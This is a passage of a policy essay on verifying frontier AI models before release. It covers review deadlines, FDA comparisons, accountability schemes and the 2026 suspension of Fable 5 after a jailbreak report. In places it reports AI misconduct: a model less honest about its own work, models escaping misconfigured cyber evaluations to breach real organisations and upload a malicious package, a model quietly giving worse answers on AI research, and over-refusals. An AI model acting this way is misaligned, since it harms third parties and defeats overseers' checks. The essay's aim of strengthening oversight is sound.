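When a developer makes a small change to a model, verifiers could reuse their findings from the previous version. This would free much of their capacity, since many releases are modest updates. But a version number is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. GPT-6.1 Astra sounded like a small update to GPT-6 Astra, yet OpenAI held it back because it was less honest about its own work. A verifier that had reused the earlier honesty results would have missed this problem.

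A safer rule would have the verifier run a short set of comparison tests on each update. If the scores match and the developer can show that it hasn't changed the safeguards, the earlier results still apply. If anything has changed noticeably, the verifier repeats the full tests in that area. For Larch, a week of comparisons might replace the government's 30 days for an update that only makes the model cheaper to run. An update that lets the model work longer without supervision should get the full 30 days.

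Reuse may save less time on broad reviews than on tests. METR reviewed the chapter on automated research in Anthropic's risk reports of February and August 2026. Each review appeared roughly two to three months after the report, so METR's experience with the first didn't visibly speed up the second. The dates alone don't prove that experience saved no time, because Anthropic's models had become much more capable in between and METR may have had more to examine.

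Accepting foreign tests would help most where two governments examine the same model. The US and UK institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly in late 2024, so they have some experience of dividing the work. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration finished assessing the inspectorates of all 28 EU countries in July 2019, and it accepts their inspections of factories that make human medicines. It still decides for itself whether to approve each drug.

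AI testers could divide their work in the same way. UK AISI could measure how often Larch builds a working exploit, and CAISI could accept the measurement if it knew the method and could repeat a sample of the tests. This would save CAISI weeks of work, and US officials would still decide whether American hospitals and utilities could cope with a model of that ability. The classified part of the American review would be harder to share, even with a close ally, so CAISI and the NSA would have to keep enough staff to do that part themselves.

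## Deadlines, and what happens when they pass

Even well-organised verifiers will sometimes run out of time, so a review window needs a default rule for what happens if it closes without a decision. If CAISI has 30 days to examine Larch and finishes only two-thirds of its tests in that time, the rule determines whether the forty trusted partners get the model the next day. Without a rule, the developer can argue that it waited as long as it promised, the testers can argue that they never agreed to the release, and the stronger side will probably get its way.

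### Four default rules

The table shows what would happen to Larch on day 31 under each rule:

| Default rule | Day 31 | Who gains from delay | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deemed clearance | All forty partners get Larch | The developer | It answers the testers' questions slowly, or submits Larch just before a holiday |
| Default hold | Larch stays with the testers | Competitors, and officials who would rather not decide | Officials block a company they dislike by doing nothing |
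| Automatic partial release | Ten partners get Larch, or all forty get it without its most dangerous functions | Those who get the partial release | The developer negotiates a "partial" release so broad that the full one hardly matters |
| Escalation | A named official gets five days to decide | Whichever side lobbies the official better | The testers leave every difficult case to the official |

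Deemed clearance, which treats a model as cleared if the agency misses its deadline, protects developers from a slow or hostile agency and gives the agency a reason to hire enough staff. A sensible version would start the clock only when the developer has handed over everything on an agreed list, and stop it while the testers wait for the developer to answer a question. But the testers could then stop the clock whenever they liked by asking another question. If they also had the power to refuse a release, they might refuse on the last day because they hadn't finished.

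If a model stays on hold when the deadline passes without a decision, the developer has a strong reason to cooperate, but officials are under almost no pressure to decide on time. People will blame an official who clears a model that criminals then use to shut down hospitals, but they will rarely notice when a slow review keeps a useful model from hospitals for an extra month.

Partial release is often a good compromise for a hosted model, since the developer can limit access by user or by function. It doesn't work for published weights, because the developer can't limit access in those ways after publication. Escalation makes one person answerable, but that person can also miss the deadline, so it needs one of the other three rules as a backup. For Larch, the best arrangement would be escalation first, with written reasons for the decision. If the official did nothing, ten partners would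 get hosted access and the weights would stay private.

### What the American measures contain

None of the main American measures of 2026 whose text is public has a default rule for review before release. Under the June executive order, a developer can go ahead with a release on day 31. This works like deemed clearance, but the order does not authorise preclearance, so the developer does not legally need to be cleared. The agencies' unpublished framework may have a more explicit rule.

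In practice the default may be closer to a hold. Ropes & Gray warned that the order's review windows and other voluntary arrangements could become de facto expectations, and OpenAI already treated them much that way with GPT-5.6. A hold that exists only because a company fears annoying the government is worse than a statutory one, because it has no end date and no court can review it.

The White House accord sets dates for companies to arrange their own controls but has no review window. California's and New York's laws don't require companies to get permission before a release, so they don't need a default rule for when a review deadline passes either.

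The U.S. House of Representatives bill, the FRONTIER Act, contains many deadlines, though none for approving a release. Their consequences differ a great deal depending on who misses them:

| Who must act | Time limit | If they miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, answering its verifier's regular report | 14 days | A fine of up to $1 million a day |
| Verifier, judging that answer | 7 days | It could lose its licence |
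| Commerce Secretary, ruling after a hearing on a provisional emergency order | 30 days | No stated penalty, but the order lapses by day 45 |
| Commerce Secretary, ruling on a request to lift an emergency order | 14 days | No stated penalty, and the order stays in force until it expires |

The Secretary's two deadlines have opposite defaults. Once a developer has asked for a hearing, the Secretary cannot issue a final order before ruling on the request. If the Secretary never rules, the provisional order lapses and the developer is free to continue. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order without materially different facts. But if a developer asks the Secretary to lift an order and gets no answer, the restriction continues. The sponsors may have intended this, but the bill would be easier to follow if it stated each default explicitly.

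### What twenty more days are worth

Suppose that Larch's testers ask for 20 more days. They estimate that the extra time has a 1% chance of preventing $10 billion of harm, and each day of delay costs $4 million. Holding the model is better if the expected benefit exceeds the cost:

chance of preventing the harm × size of the harm > days × cost per day

The expected benefit of holding Larch is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, and the cost is 20 × $4 million, or $80 million, so holding is better by $20 million. If the chance is only 0.5%, the benefit falls to $50 million and the developer should release Larch. The break-even chance is 0.8%.

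The 1% is the product of several guesses, which might be a 10% chance that Larch has a serious fault, a 50% chance that 20 more days of testing would reveal it, and a 20% chance that the fault would otherwise lead to the $10 billion disaster. If the chance of finding the fault were only 25%, the result would drop to 0.5% and the recommendation would change.

The right length for testing also depends on how the benefit is spread over the 20 days. If the first ten days provide 0.8 percentage points of the 1%, they are worth $80 million and cost $40 million. The last ten are then worth only $20 million but also cost $40 million, so the testers should get ten days instead of twenty.

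The developer and the public will often do this sum differently. If Larch's developer expected to pay for only a tenth of the damage from any disaster, its own expected benefit from holding would be $10 million, and it would release the model. The $4 million a day is uncertain too. Sales that move to a competitor during the delay hurt the developer but do little harm to society. A hospital that can't repair its systems, however, may lose far more than the price of a subscription.

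The chance of a disaster is hardest to estimate for new capabilities because there are no past cases to count. An engineer can use past failures to estimate how often a familiar engine part will fail. But when OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra, it had never released a model at its Critical level for hacking, so no one could say from experience whether the chance of a disaster was 0.5% or 1%. Honest experts might differ by a factor of ten, and in this example a factor of two would reverse the decision.

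Irreversible releases are difficult for a different reason, which is that the developer can't limit the harm by withdrawing the model. If the developer hosts Larch and could prevent 60% of the harm by withdrawing it quickly, 20 more days of review would prevent only the other 40%, worth an expected $40 million, so releasing would be better. If the developer publishes the weights, the full $100 million is at stake. Waiting also keeps the choice open, since the developer can publish the weights later. When the probability is a guess, that is a strong reason to favour holding back weights and partially releasing hosted models.

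### Drug review since 1992

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked to deadlines for more than thirty years. In the 1980s and early 1990s, patients and drug companies complained that it was too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire more reviewers, and the agency commits to performance goals in return.

*FDA deadlines compromise drug safety* (Outsourcing-Pharma, 2008) reports that the FDA's original goal was to act on 90% of applications within 12 months, and that the agency risked funding cuts if it fell short. In 1997 Congress shortened the standard period to 10 months and kept a 6-month period for priority drugs, those that promise a major improvement in treatment. The FDA can meet a deadline by replying that the evidence isn't good enough. If it misses the date, the drug stays off the market by default.

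KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The deadlines don't account for the whole drop, because the fees also paid for more staff.

*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) examined whether the faster schedule had affected safety. It used approval times for new drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). Many approvals came just before the deadline. Harvard Gazette (2008) reports that companies were more likely to later withdraw the drugs approved at that point for safety reasons, or to change their labels or manufacture.

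*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a longer study, also found that approvals clustered just before deadlines. The drugs approved then had higher rates of withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the agency may have cut short the last stage of review, when it discusses labels and how to manage the remaining risks. The study associates the later safety problems with tens of thousands of additional hospitalisations, adverse reactions and deaths.

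The study convincingly explains why a competent agency might rush. A missed deadline is obvious at once, and the funding cut follows quickly. A poor decision may take years to show, and even then people may not trace it to the hurried review. The same explanation applies to AI testers, because a late report on Larch would annoy its developer immediately, while people might never trace a fault to the test that missed it.

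The FDA disputed the 2008 results, and Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the agency was preparing a rebuttal. *Time Enough for Safety*, a later comment by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, challenged the 2012 analysis. Differences between the drugs could also explain the results. Difficult applications take longest to review, so they are more likely to reach the deadline, and difficult drugs may cause more trouble later however long the FDA spends on them. The 2012 study compared similar drugs to reduce this problem, but records can't capture everything that makes a drug hard to judge. The cluster of decisions before each deadline is good evidence that deadlines change when officials decide, while the evidence that deadlines make those decisions worse is suggestive but contested.

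Even if the safety effect is real, the deadlines may have been worthwhile, since faster access could outweigh the harm, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, an opinion article, argues more strongly against slow review. It cites Sam Peltzman's 1973 finding that stricter drug rules from 1962 had greatly slowed new medicines without measurably improving safety. It also argues that the standard of proof should depend on the disease. Drug trials normally accept a 2.5% risk of a useless drug passing by chance. For pancreatic cancer, a calculation that also weighs the risk of rejecting a useful drug puts the best level at roughly 24% to 28%, because patients who will soon die have little to lose from a drug that doesn't work.

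That reasoning is sound for drugs, but it applies poorly to AI. A patient who takes a drug also bears most of the risk, but when a bank benefits from using Larch, a hospital that has never heard of it may suffer the attack.

The comparison with drug approval has other weaknesses. A company applies to the FDA after years of clinical trials, so the agency mostly examines finished evidence, whereas AI testers have to produce much of the evidence during the review window. A developer can also change a model every week after approval, while a drug stays the same. A model may behave better because it is being tested, which a drug can't do. A ten-month review would be far too long for a model that its developer will replace in two months. Finally, researchers had half a century of drug approvals to study, but there are so few frontier models that it may take many years to tell whether hurried AI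 reviews do harm.

One lesson does carry over to AI testing. Carpenter and his co-authors, quoted in Psychiatric Times, favoured "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines", which they thought would be just as efficient and safer. AI testers could follow that advice fairly easily, since adding a second team shortens the wait without shortening any review. The fees are a harder question. Critics of the 1992 law complained that it made the FDA too dependent on the companies it regulated, and an AI tester would depend on far fewer companies.

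### A named person, a supervisor and two clocks

Setting a deadline assumes that the reviewer can finish in time. If models keep getting harder to check and quicker to build, reviewers will run out of time on one model after another. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, address this problem with three measures. They define control as a person's ability to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, stop the system and reverse what it has done, where that person has something to lose by failing to act.

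The first measure is to make a named person responsible for every important decision, including the earlier ones that lead to a release, such as which incidents count as minor. Before acting, the company records who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. Later it adds the outcome. The public sees a summary with the decider's name. The challengers' names stay with an independent supervisor, so that junior staff can object safely. If a manager overrides a warning and a disaster follows, the record will show who overrode it.

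A rule like this could make executives too timid. A surgeon judged only on deaths can improve the figures by refusing the sickest patients, and a manager who would be fired over any accident could refuse every release. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore have reviewers judge how the manager made the decision, not its outcome. A manager who disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings in writing should keep the job even if the model later caused harm.

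Their second measure turns the embedded evaluator into a supervisor. Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can report what they find but can't stop anything. A supervisor would have similar access, money from a common fund, and the power to stop a short published list of actions:

- starting a training run above a set amount of computing
- releasing a model above a set level of capability
- letting AI agents work outside an isolated environment.

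A concern would go first to a named senior person at the company, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. This default rule of escalation has the weakness described above, because somebody must still specify what happens if the board misses its deadline. The three actions on this list should then be put on hold, since all are hard to undo.

The third measure is to publish two numbers for each generation of models. Time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a review whose contents the team set in advance. The supervisor should measure both, because a developer could record the start of the build late or declare a review finished early. To make cheating harder, the supervisor would record each stage of the build separately, keep the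 raw logs and publish any change to how the times are measured.

A growing backlog of checks could show up on the clocks. Suppose each new version of Larch takes 70 days to build and 80 days to check, and a single team checks them one at a time. The team would start checking the second version ten days late, the third twenty days late, and the eighth only when the ninth was ready.

A longer checking time isn't always dangerous, because a second team would clear this backlog easily. Rosenbacke and colleagues rightly treat the two clocks as a warning and not as a measure of safety. "Review debt" matters more. This is their term for serious questions about one model that remain open when the company trains or releases the next. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of something similar. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider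 significance until an audit in July.

Each company would publish a rule in advance for what it must finish before the next step. For Larch, the rule might be that the next version can't go to trusted partners until three things have happened:

1. The reviewers have completed every test on the list they fixed beforehand.
2. The developer has repaired each serious fault, or a named executive has accepted it in writing.
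3. Someone has investigated every incident in which Larch acted outside its instructions.

If checking falls behind, the next version's release is delayed until the checking catches up. The developer could shorten the delay by paying for more reviewers. Any decision to override the delay would have to be published with reasons. Repairs to the current model should be exempt, or the rule would delay the fixes it is meant to encourage.

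This is better than a fixed window in one respect, because the wait ends when the work is done. But it gives the reviewers no reason to hurry, and a company that writes its own rule can make the list of tests very short. An outer time limit would help with the first problem. If the reviewers hadn't finished in, say, 90 days, the matter could go to a named official, who would have to explain the delay.

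Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to first publish their clocks and rules voluntarily. The power to stop a company would come later through a contract, which would take effect only once enough developers had signed, so that none had to slow down alone. They collect fifty older examples of similar controls, from football referees to bank supervisors, but no frontier developer has tried the full scheme. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions. Publishing the clocks would be easy enough to try anyway, and after two or three generations of models, people could judge whether the numbers are useful.

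### Restrictions that expire

A government that restricts a model in an emergency may find it easier to leave the restriction in place than to decide that the danger has passed. If the restriction has an expiry date, officials have to act to keep it. Otherwise it ends without the company having to prove that its model is safe.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a final emergency order can follow a provisional one, so a developer could face up to 135 days of restrictions before the Secretary had to renew an order. The Secretary must lift an order early if the developer meets the conditions written into it.

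The first 45 days are the weak point. Except for constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until a final one replaces it. Since the leading model usually keeps its place for about seven weeks, a Secretary could take away most of a company's lead with an order that no judge had examined. The Secretary would have to send Congress a copy within three days, which is some protection, but a quick court hearing after two weeks would be better.

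Expiry can also lift a restriction that is still needed. If a busy official misses the day-90 deadline, Larch could go on the market overnight, even though it is no less dangerous than before. An order could instead lapse in steps, with the trusted partners regaining access first and the public two weeks later. That would give officials time to notice their mistake.

Renewals may also become routine. Under the bill, the Secretary who issued the order decides whether to renew it, and people are often reluctant to conclude that their own earlier warning no longer holds. *Who Can Say No?* suggests a short emergency stop that only the independent body can extend. This is a good safeguard because someone with no stake in the original decision has to look at the evidence.

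A deadline can protect the public if a permission ends when it passes. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every AI agent should have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date, after which it stops unless the owner renews it. If a bank forgets about an agent that uses Larch to scan its network, the agent shuts down on that date. In a staged release, a developer could likewise grant each partner access for 60 days at a time. Partners that had stopped using the model or reporting what they found would lose access at the end of their term.

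### Renegotiating a missed deadline

People who miss a deadline often get a new one. Sometimes an extension is justified, as when the EU postponed parts of its AI Act because the technical standards weren't ready. But people may then learn to expect extensions. The White House accord has no penalty for a company without an auditor on 31 December, so whether its deadlines are met depends on whether those involved would be embarrassed to miss them.

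The American drug law handles this better than most. Congress has to renew it every five years, which gives the FDA, the companies and patients a regular chance to revise the goals based on several years of results. For a single application, the FDA can add three months if the company submits a major amendment during the review. AI testers could have a similar rule. If Larch's developer replaced the model's filters on day 25, the testers would get another ten days, but they would get no extra time just for starting late.

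The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* describes several ways Congress can make an agency keep to a date, ranging from non-binding time frames to firm statutory deadlines and penalties for missing them. People affected by a delay can also sue, but only if the law requires the agency to take a particular action. A court will dismiss the case if the law says only that CAISI *may* examine a model. If CAISI *shall* report within 30 days, the developer can sue to enforce that deadline, though the lawsuit could easily take longer than the model stays in use.

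Cutting a slow agency's budget is probably the worst penalty, though it is the most tempting. Carpenter and colleagues point out that it may leave the agency with fewer resources to speed up its work. If CAISI missed its deadline for Larch because it had only one team of hackers, cutting the money for their salaries would delay the next review even more. Congress could instead require CAISI to publish the reason for the delay within a week and pass the unfinished tests to an accredited private verifier.

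## What goes unchecked when duties are split

Passing unfinished tests to another verifier works only if somebody has recorded which tests are unfinished. Several bodies can each do their own work well and on time, and still leave part of a model unchecked. This can happen in four ways:

| Gap | How it could happen with Larch, the invented hacking model | Real example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the duty | No rule makes anyone test Larch together with the weaker model that answers when its filters block a request | The FRONTIER Act makes nobody decide before launch whether the public should get a model, and most laws barely cover internal use |
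| Each party assumes another has done the check | CAISI tests Larch's hacking skills and leaves the filters to a private verifier, which thinks CAISI tested both | Anthropic and US officials disagree about whether the government approved the launch of Fable 5 |
| A verifier lacks information that someone else holds | A bank sees Larch leave its assigned network and tells only the developer | Under EU law, a company that reports a serious incident need not tell the developer of the underlying model |
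| The model or its safeguards change after the check | The developer loosens a filter a week after the testers finish | Anthropic changed one of Fable 5's safeguards soon after its release |

More testing does little to help when nobody has been assigned a duty, because testers check what their agreements cover. A written list of duties can easily prevent mistaken assumptions about who checks what, but such assumptions are hard to notice because everyone believes the check took place. Missing information is harder to fix because there may be a good reason to keep it secret. A long series of checks makes later changes to the model more likely, because the developer keeps working on it in the meantime.

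### When several checks help

Suppose three verifiers each have a 60% chance of finding a particular flaw in Larch. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%, so the chance that at least one finds it is 93.6%. If all three rely on the same evidence, such as one test report from the developer, they succeed or fail together and the chance stays at 60%.

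Verifiers who work separately can also miss the same flaws, because some flaws are hard for anyone to find. Suppose half of Larch's flaws are easy and each verifier finds 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each finds only 30%. Each verifier still finds 60% on average, but together they now find 99.9% of the easy flaws and only 65.7% of the hard ones, or 82.8% overall.

| Three verifiers | Chance that at least one finds a flaw |
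|---|---|
| All rely on the same evidence | 60% |
| Separate work, but the same flaws are hard for all of them | 82.8% |
| As above, but a weaker verifier with different strengths replaces one of them | 92.3% |
| Fully independent | 93.6% |

The weaker verifier finds only 30% of the easy flaws but 70% of the hard ones, so its average is 50%. It still adds far more than a third verifier with the usual strengths. A hospital's engineers may be worse than CAISI at finding flaws in Larch and still be useful, because they would try things CAISI would not think of.

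Extra checks also produce extra false alarms. If three independent verifiers each wrongly flag 10% of safe models, about 27% of safe models will receive at least one false alarm. Someone then has to judge which alarms matter. When a model goes on sale to the public, thousands of people start looking for weaknesses, and some will find one.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few partners in Project Glasswing for defensive work. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Nobody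 found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards for a wide range of tasks. Anthropic warned at launch that people would probably find narrower ones.

Within two days, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and offers its models on a cloud platform, found a way to get Fable to do some security work that the safeguards should have blocked. Nolan (2026) reports in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter on 11 June with White House officials, who sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Sexton points out that the officials who heard the warning had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations.

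Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's own posts give the times of what followed:

| Date in 2026 (Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | According to a source at Anthropic, the government gives the company 90 minutes to take both models down. |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's export-control order. |
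| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5. |
| 26 June | The government allows Mythos 5 to return to a set of US organisations. |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models. |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide on Anthropic's own services, and cloud platforms follow. |

The order barred foreign nationals from accessing either model, wherever they lived, unless Anthropic obtained a licence. It also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including American customers, whom the order did not cover.

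The legal basis was uncertain. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the authority plausible but the facts murky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. The Commerce Department cited a rule about military-intelligence users from particular countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to nearly all foreign nationals. The essay also questions whether using a hosted model counts as an export, since the user receives an answer but not the model's weights or source code. That objection is persuasive, and it matters for other releases because most frontier models are available only as hosted models.

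Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but returned first because the government could approve each recipient, which is a sensible order for a staged release. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

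It is less clear how much the repair achieved. When the new filter blocks a request, Fable hands it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find the same software flaws that Fable had found in Amazon's report. The user may therefore get much the same help unless the older model's safeguards also stop the request. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users complained about this within days, and about refusals to answer basic biology questions.

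### What the parties dispute

Both sides agree that Amazon reported a weakness and that the government acted on it, but they disagree about how serious it was and whether Anthropic could have avoided the order. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable, and that Amodei refused. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the problem.

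Both accounts could be honest. Amodei argued on calls with senior officials that they had misunderstood the issue, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which relays Politico's reporting. Officials who believed the danger was urgent could easily have taken his argument for a refusal.

The parties also disagree about what the government had agreed to before the launch. Anthropic says it had explicit approval to release Fable. Two days earlier, a source close to the company had made a weaker claim, that Anthropic gave notice several times and the government did not object. Officials accused the company of failing to honour the executive order of 2 June. According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible by demanding unhackable*, the complaint was that Anthropic did not wait for a planned clearinghouse that could have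 signed off on the release. But the order assigned its clearinghouse to handle software flaws and did not require permission for a release, and the review process was not due until August. Neither side had a document that settled whether Anthropic should have waited, so Anthropic could reasonably think it had done enough while officials could think it had not.

Accounts of Amazon's role differ too. Nolan's sources say Jassy brought up the weakness on a call arranged for another purpose. Politico's source says Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios.

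Some people suspect the administration wanted to punish Anthropic. The company was already suing the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk. Officials had also threatened export controls around the start of June, after learning that a foreign organisation with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Anthropic revoked that access, and a source close to the company says the threat did not prompt the decision. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* cites a *Washington Post* report that the conflict began when Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing on 2 June. A White House official denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. This history makes a hostile motive plausible, but officials could also have acted out of security concerns about who had Mythos.

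The public evidence on the technical question favours Anthropic, though most of it comes from the company itself. Anthropic tested older and competing models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security expert with whom Anthropic shared Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report. More than 100 security experts and executives asked the government to lift the controls, arguing that Fable's ability to find flaws was not unique.

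The most useful test would have been to run Amazon's examples on several models that were already public, which would have shown officials whether the weakness gave attackers anything new. CAISI could probably have done that in a day, but nobody had the duty to do it before the government acted. The officials who could restrict Fable also had Amazon's warning without knowing what earlier testers had learned from weeks of attacking the model's safeguards.

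### The models UK AISI could not test

UK AISI had helped test Fable 5 before its launch, but in September 2026 it lost early access to several newer models. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September after giving it to American testers but not to the institute. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, this was the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of its pre-release tests. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access.

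On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The companies did not confirm the request to ITPro before its article was published. British officials quoted by the *Financial Times* saw the exclusion from Mythos 5.1 as part of a wider protectionist shift among American companies.

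The institute still had some access. It tested GPT-6 Astra before the public release early that month, and said it was continuing to work with the US government and both companies. A policy of testing in America first can still allow British testing before release if the Americans finish early enough. But when a model launches soon after its American review, it may reach the public before anyone else has tested it.

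The United States has a reasonable claim to examine models from American companies before foreign governments do, especially if the tests are classified. But it would lose by keeping UK AISI out, because the institute has far more money than CAISI and its own simulated attacks, and is likely to find some flaws that CAISI misses. UK AISI also had no published American results to use instead, since CAISI had stopped releasing its assessments. A fixed period for the American tests, after which the developer could share the model with UK AISI, would let the United States test first without excluding the institute.

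### Who is responsible for containing a model during a test

A test can cause harm if the model gets out of the test environment. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious package that Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI, a public library of Python code, ran on 15 systems. The attack on Hugging Face that same month also began in a cyber evaluation that OpenAI ran with its own models.

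When an outside evaluator builds the test environment, it knows which connections are open and which targets are real. The developer runs the model and can monitor and stop it. Each can therefore assume that the other is handling containment. The evaluator may expect the developer to notice an attack on a real company, while the developer sees commands that look exactly like those in a successful exercise.

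The evaluator should be responsible for building a closed environment, because only it can see the whole network. Before the first run, it should try to reach an outside address from inside the environment and confirm that every target belongs to the test. The developer should check those results before handing over a version of the model with fewer safeguards, and should be able to end the run if the model contacts anything not on the agreed list of targets.

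If only one party is to answer for an escape, it should be the developer, which can refuse to start a test whose environment it has not checked. But a developer could use the danger of escape as an excuse to keep critical evaluators out, so an evaluator whose setup fails the check should get written reasons and a chance to fix it. A containment failure can also reduce outside checking. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations in response to its incidents. Making one company both developer and evaluator does not guarantee containment, since OpenAI held both roles when Hugging Face was attacked.

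### One owner and one evidence file

The simplest remedy for duties that nobody was assigned, or that each party assumed another had done, is to make one person accountable for each stage gate. *Who Can Say No?* similarly proposes naming the person behind each important decision. The accountable person would keep the list of checks, confirm who had done each one and report any that nobody had done. This person would be an executive at the developer if the release were voluntary, or an official if the law required approval.

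The government should speak through one official. On 12 June Amodei faced the Treasury Secretary, the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director, among others. One official could have put the government's position on Fable in writing before the launch, even if that position was only that CAISI had finished its tests and had no power to approve anything.

The owner would need a shared evidence file to know what the verifiers had found. For Larch, it would record:

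- the exact version of the model and safeguards that each verifier tested
- what access the verifier had, how long it worked and which tests it left unfinished
- the flaws it found, and whether the developer has repaired them
- every later change to the model, its safeguards or its permissions
- who has been told of each serious incident.

A shared file can make verifiers less independent, which reduces the benefit of having several. If CAISI writes that Larch's filters are strong, a private verifier may check them less carefully, and the chance that at least one verifier finds a flaw falls from 93.6% towards 60%. Each verifier should therefore record its own findings before it can read the others'. After that, sharing is clearly better, because findings that aren't shared may never reach the gate's owner. If each of three verifiers finds the flaw 60% of the time but has only an 80% chance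 of getting the finding to the owner, the chance that the owner hears of it falls from 93.6% to 85.9%.

Such a file would be valuable to thieves, especially if it contained working jailbreaks. Verifiers could keep the methods to themselves and record in the file only what each one made possible and how severe it was. The classified part could hold the NSA's results, and anyone without access to it would see only a rating. This would not help UK AISI if the US government refused to share the file, so access for foreign testers would have to be agreed before a model was ready.

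### Repeat checks and incident reports

Fable 5's safeguards changed soon after its launch. At first, the model gave worse answers to some questions about building advanced AI and didn't tell the user. After researchers reacted angrily, Anthropic made it refuse openly or pass the question to a weaker model, as *Behold Mythos!* reports. The cyber filter changed before 1 July, and Anthropic promised to adjust it further so that it would block fewer harmless requests. A verifier's report from early June was therefore out of date a month later.

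Which tests a verifier repeats could depend on what changed:

| Change to Larch | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Further training | Comparison tests of capabilities and safeguards, then full tests wherever the results differ |
| A stricter filter | An attempt to use the old weakness, and a count of legitimate requests that the filter now blocks |
| A looser filter | Full safeguard tests in that area |
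| New tools or longer unsupervised work | Tests of capabilities and containment |
| A different model to answer blocked requests | Tests of both models together |

A developer should deploy a stricter filter immediately and have it tested afterwards, because waiting would leave a known weakness open, but it should wait for test results before loosening a filter. Anthropic has promised to share the safeguards it builds in response to serious jailbreaks so that government testers can examine them. It has not promised to wait for their findings before loosening a filter, which is when the public would most need the check.

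Anthropic has also promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. Those notices should also go to every verifier that tested the model, including private ones and, where the law allows, UK AISI. A verifier that learns what it missed can repeat its tests and improve them for the next model. Cloud platforms should get the notices too if they need to watch for the same method among their customers.

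Recipients would need a common way to judge how serious a report is, or every narrow jailbreak could set off another scramble like the one in June. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much more a jailbreak lets a user do than existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would have scored low on what it adds to existing tools, the criterion that matters most for deciding whether to withdraw a model.

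A developer should not be the only one to score a report about its own product. Larch's developer could send its score to all the verifiers within a day, and CAISI could check that score by running the same method on public models. If CAISI found that Larch gave attackers much more help than those models did, the developer could restrict the affected function first and suspend the whole model only if that failed.
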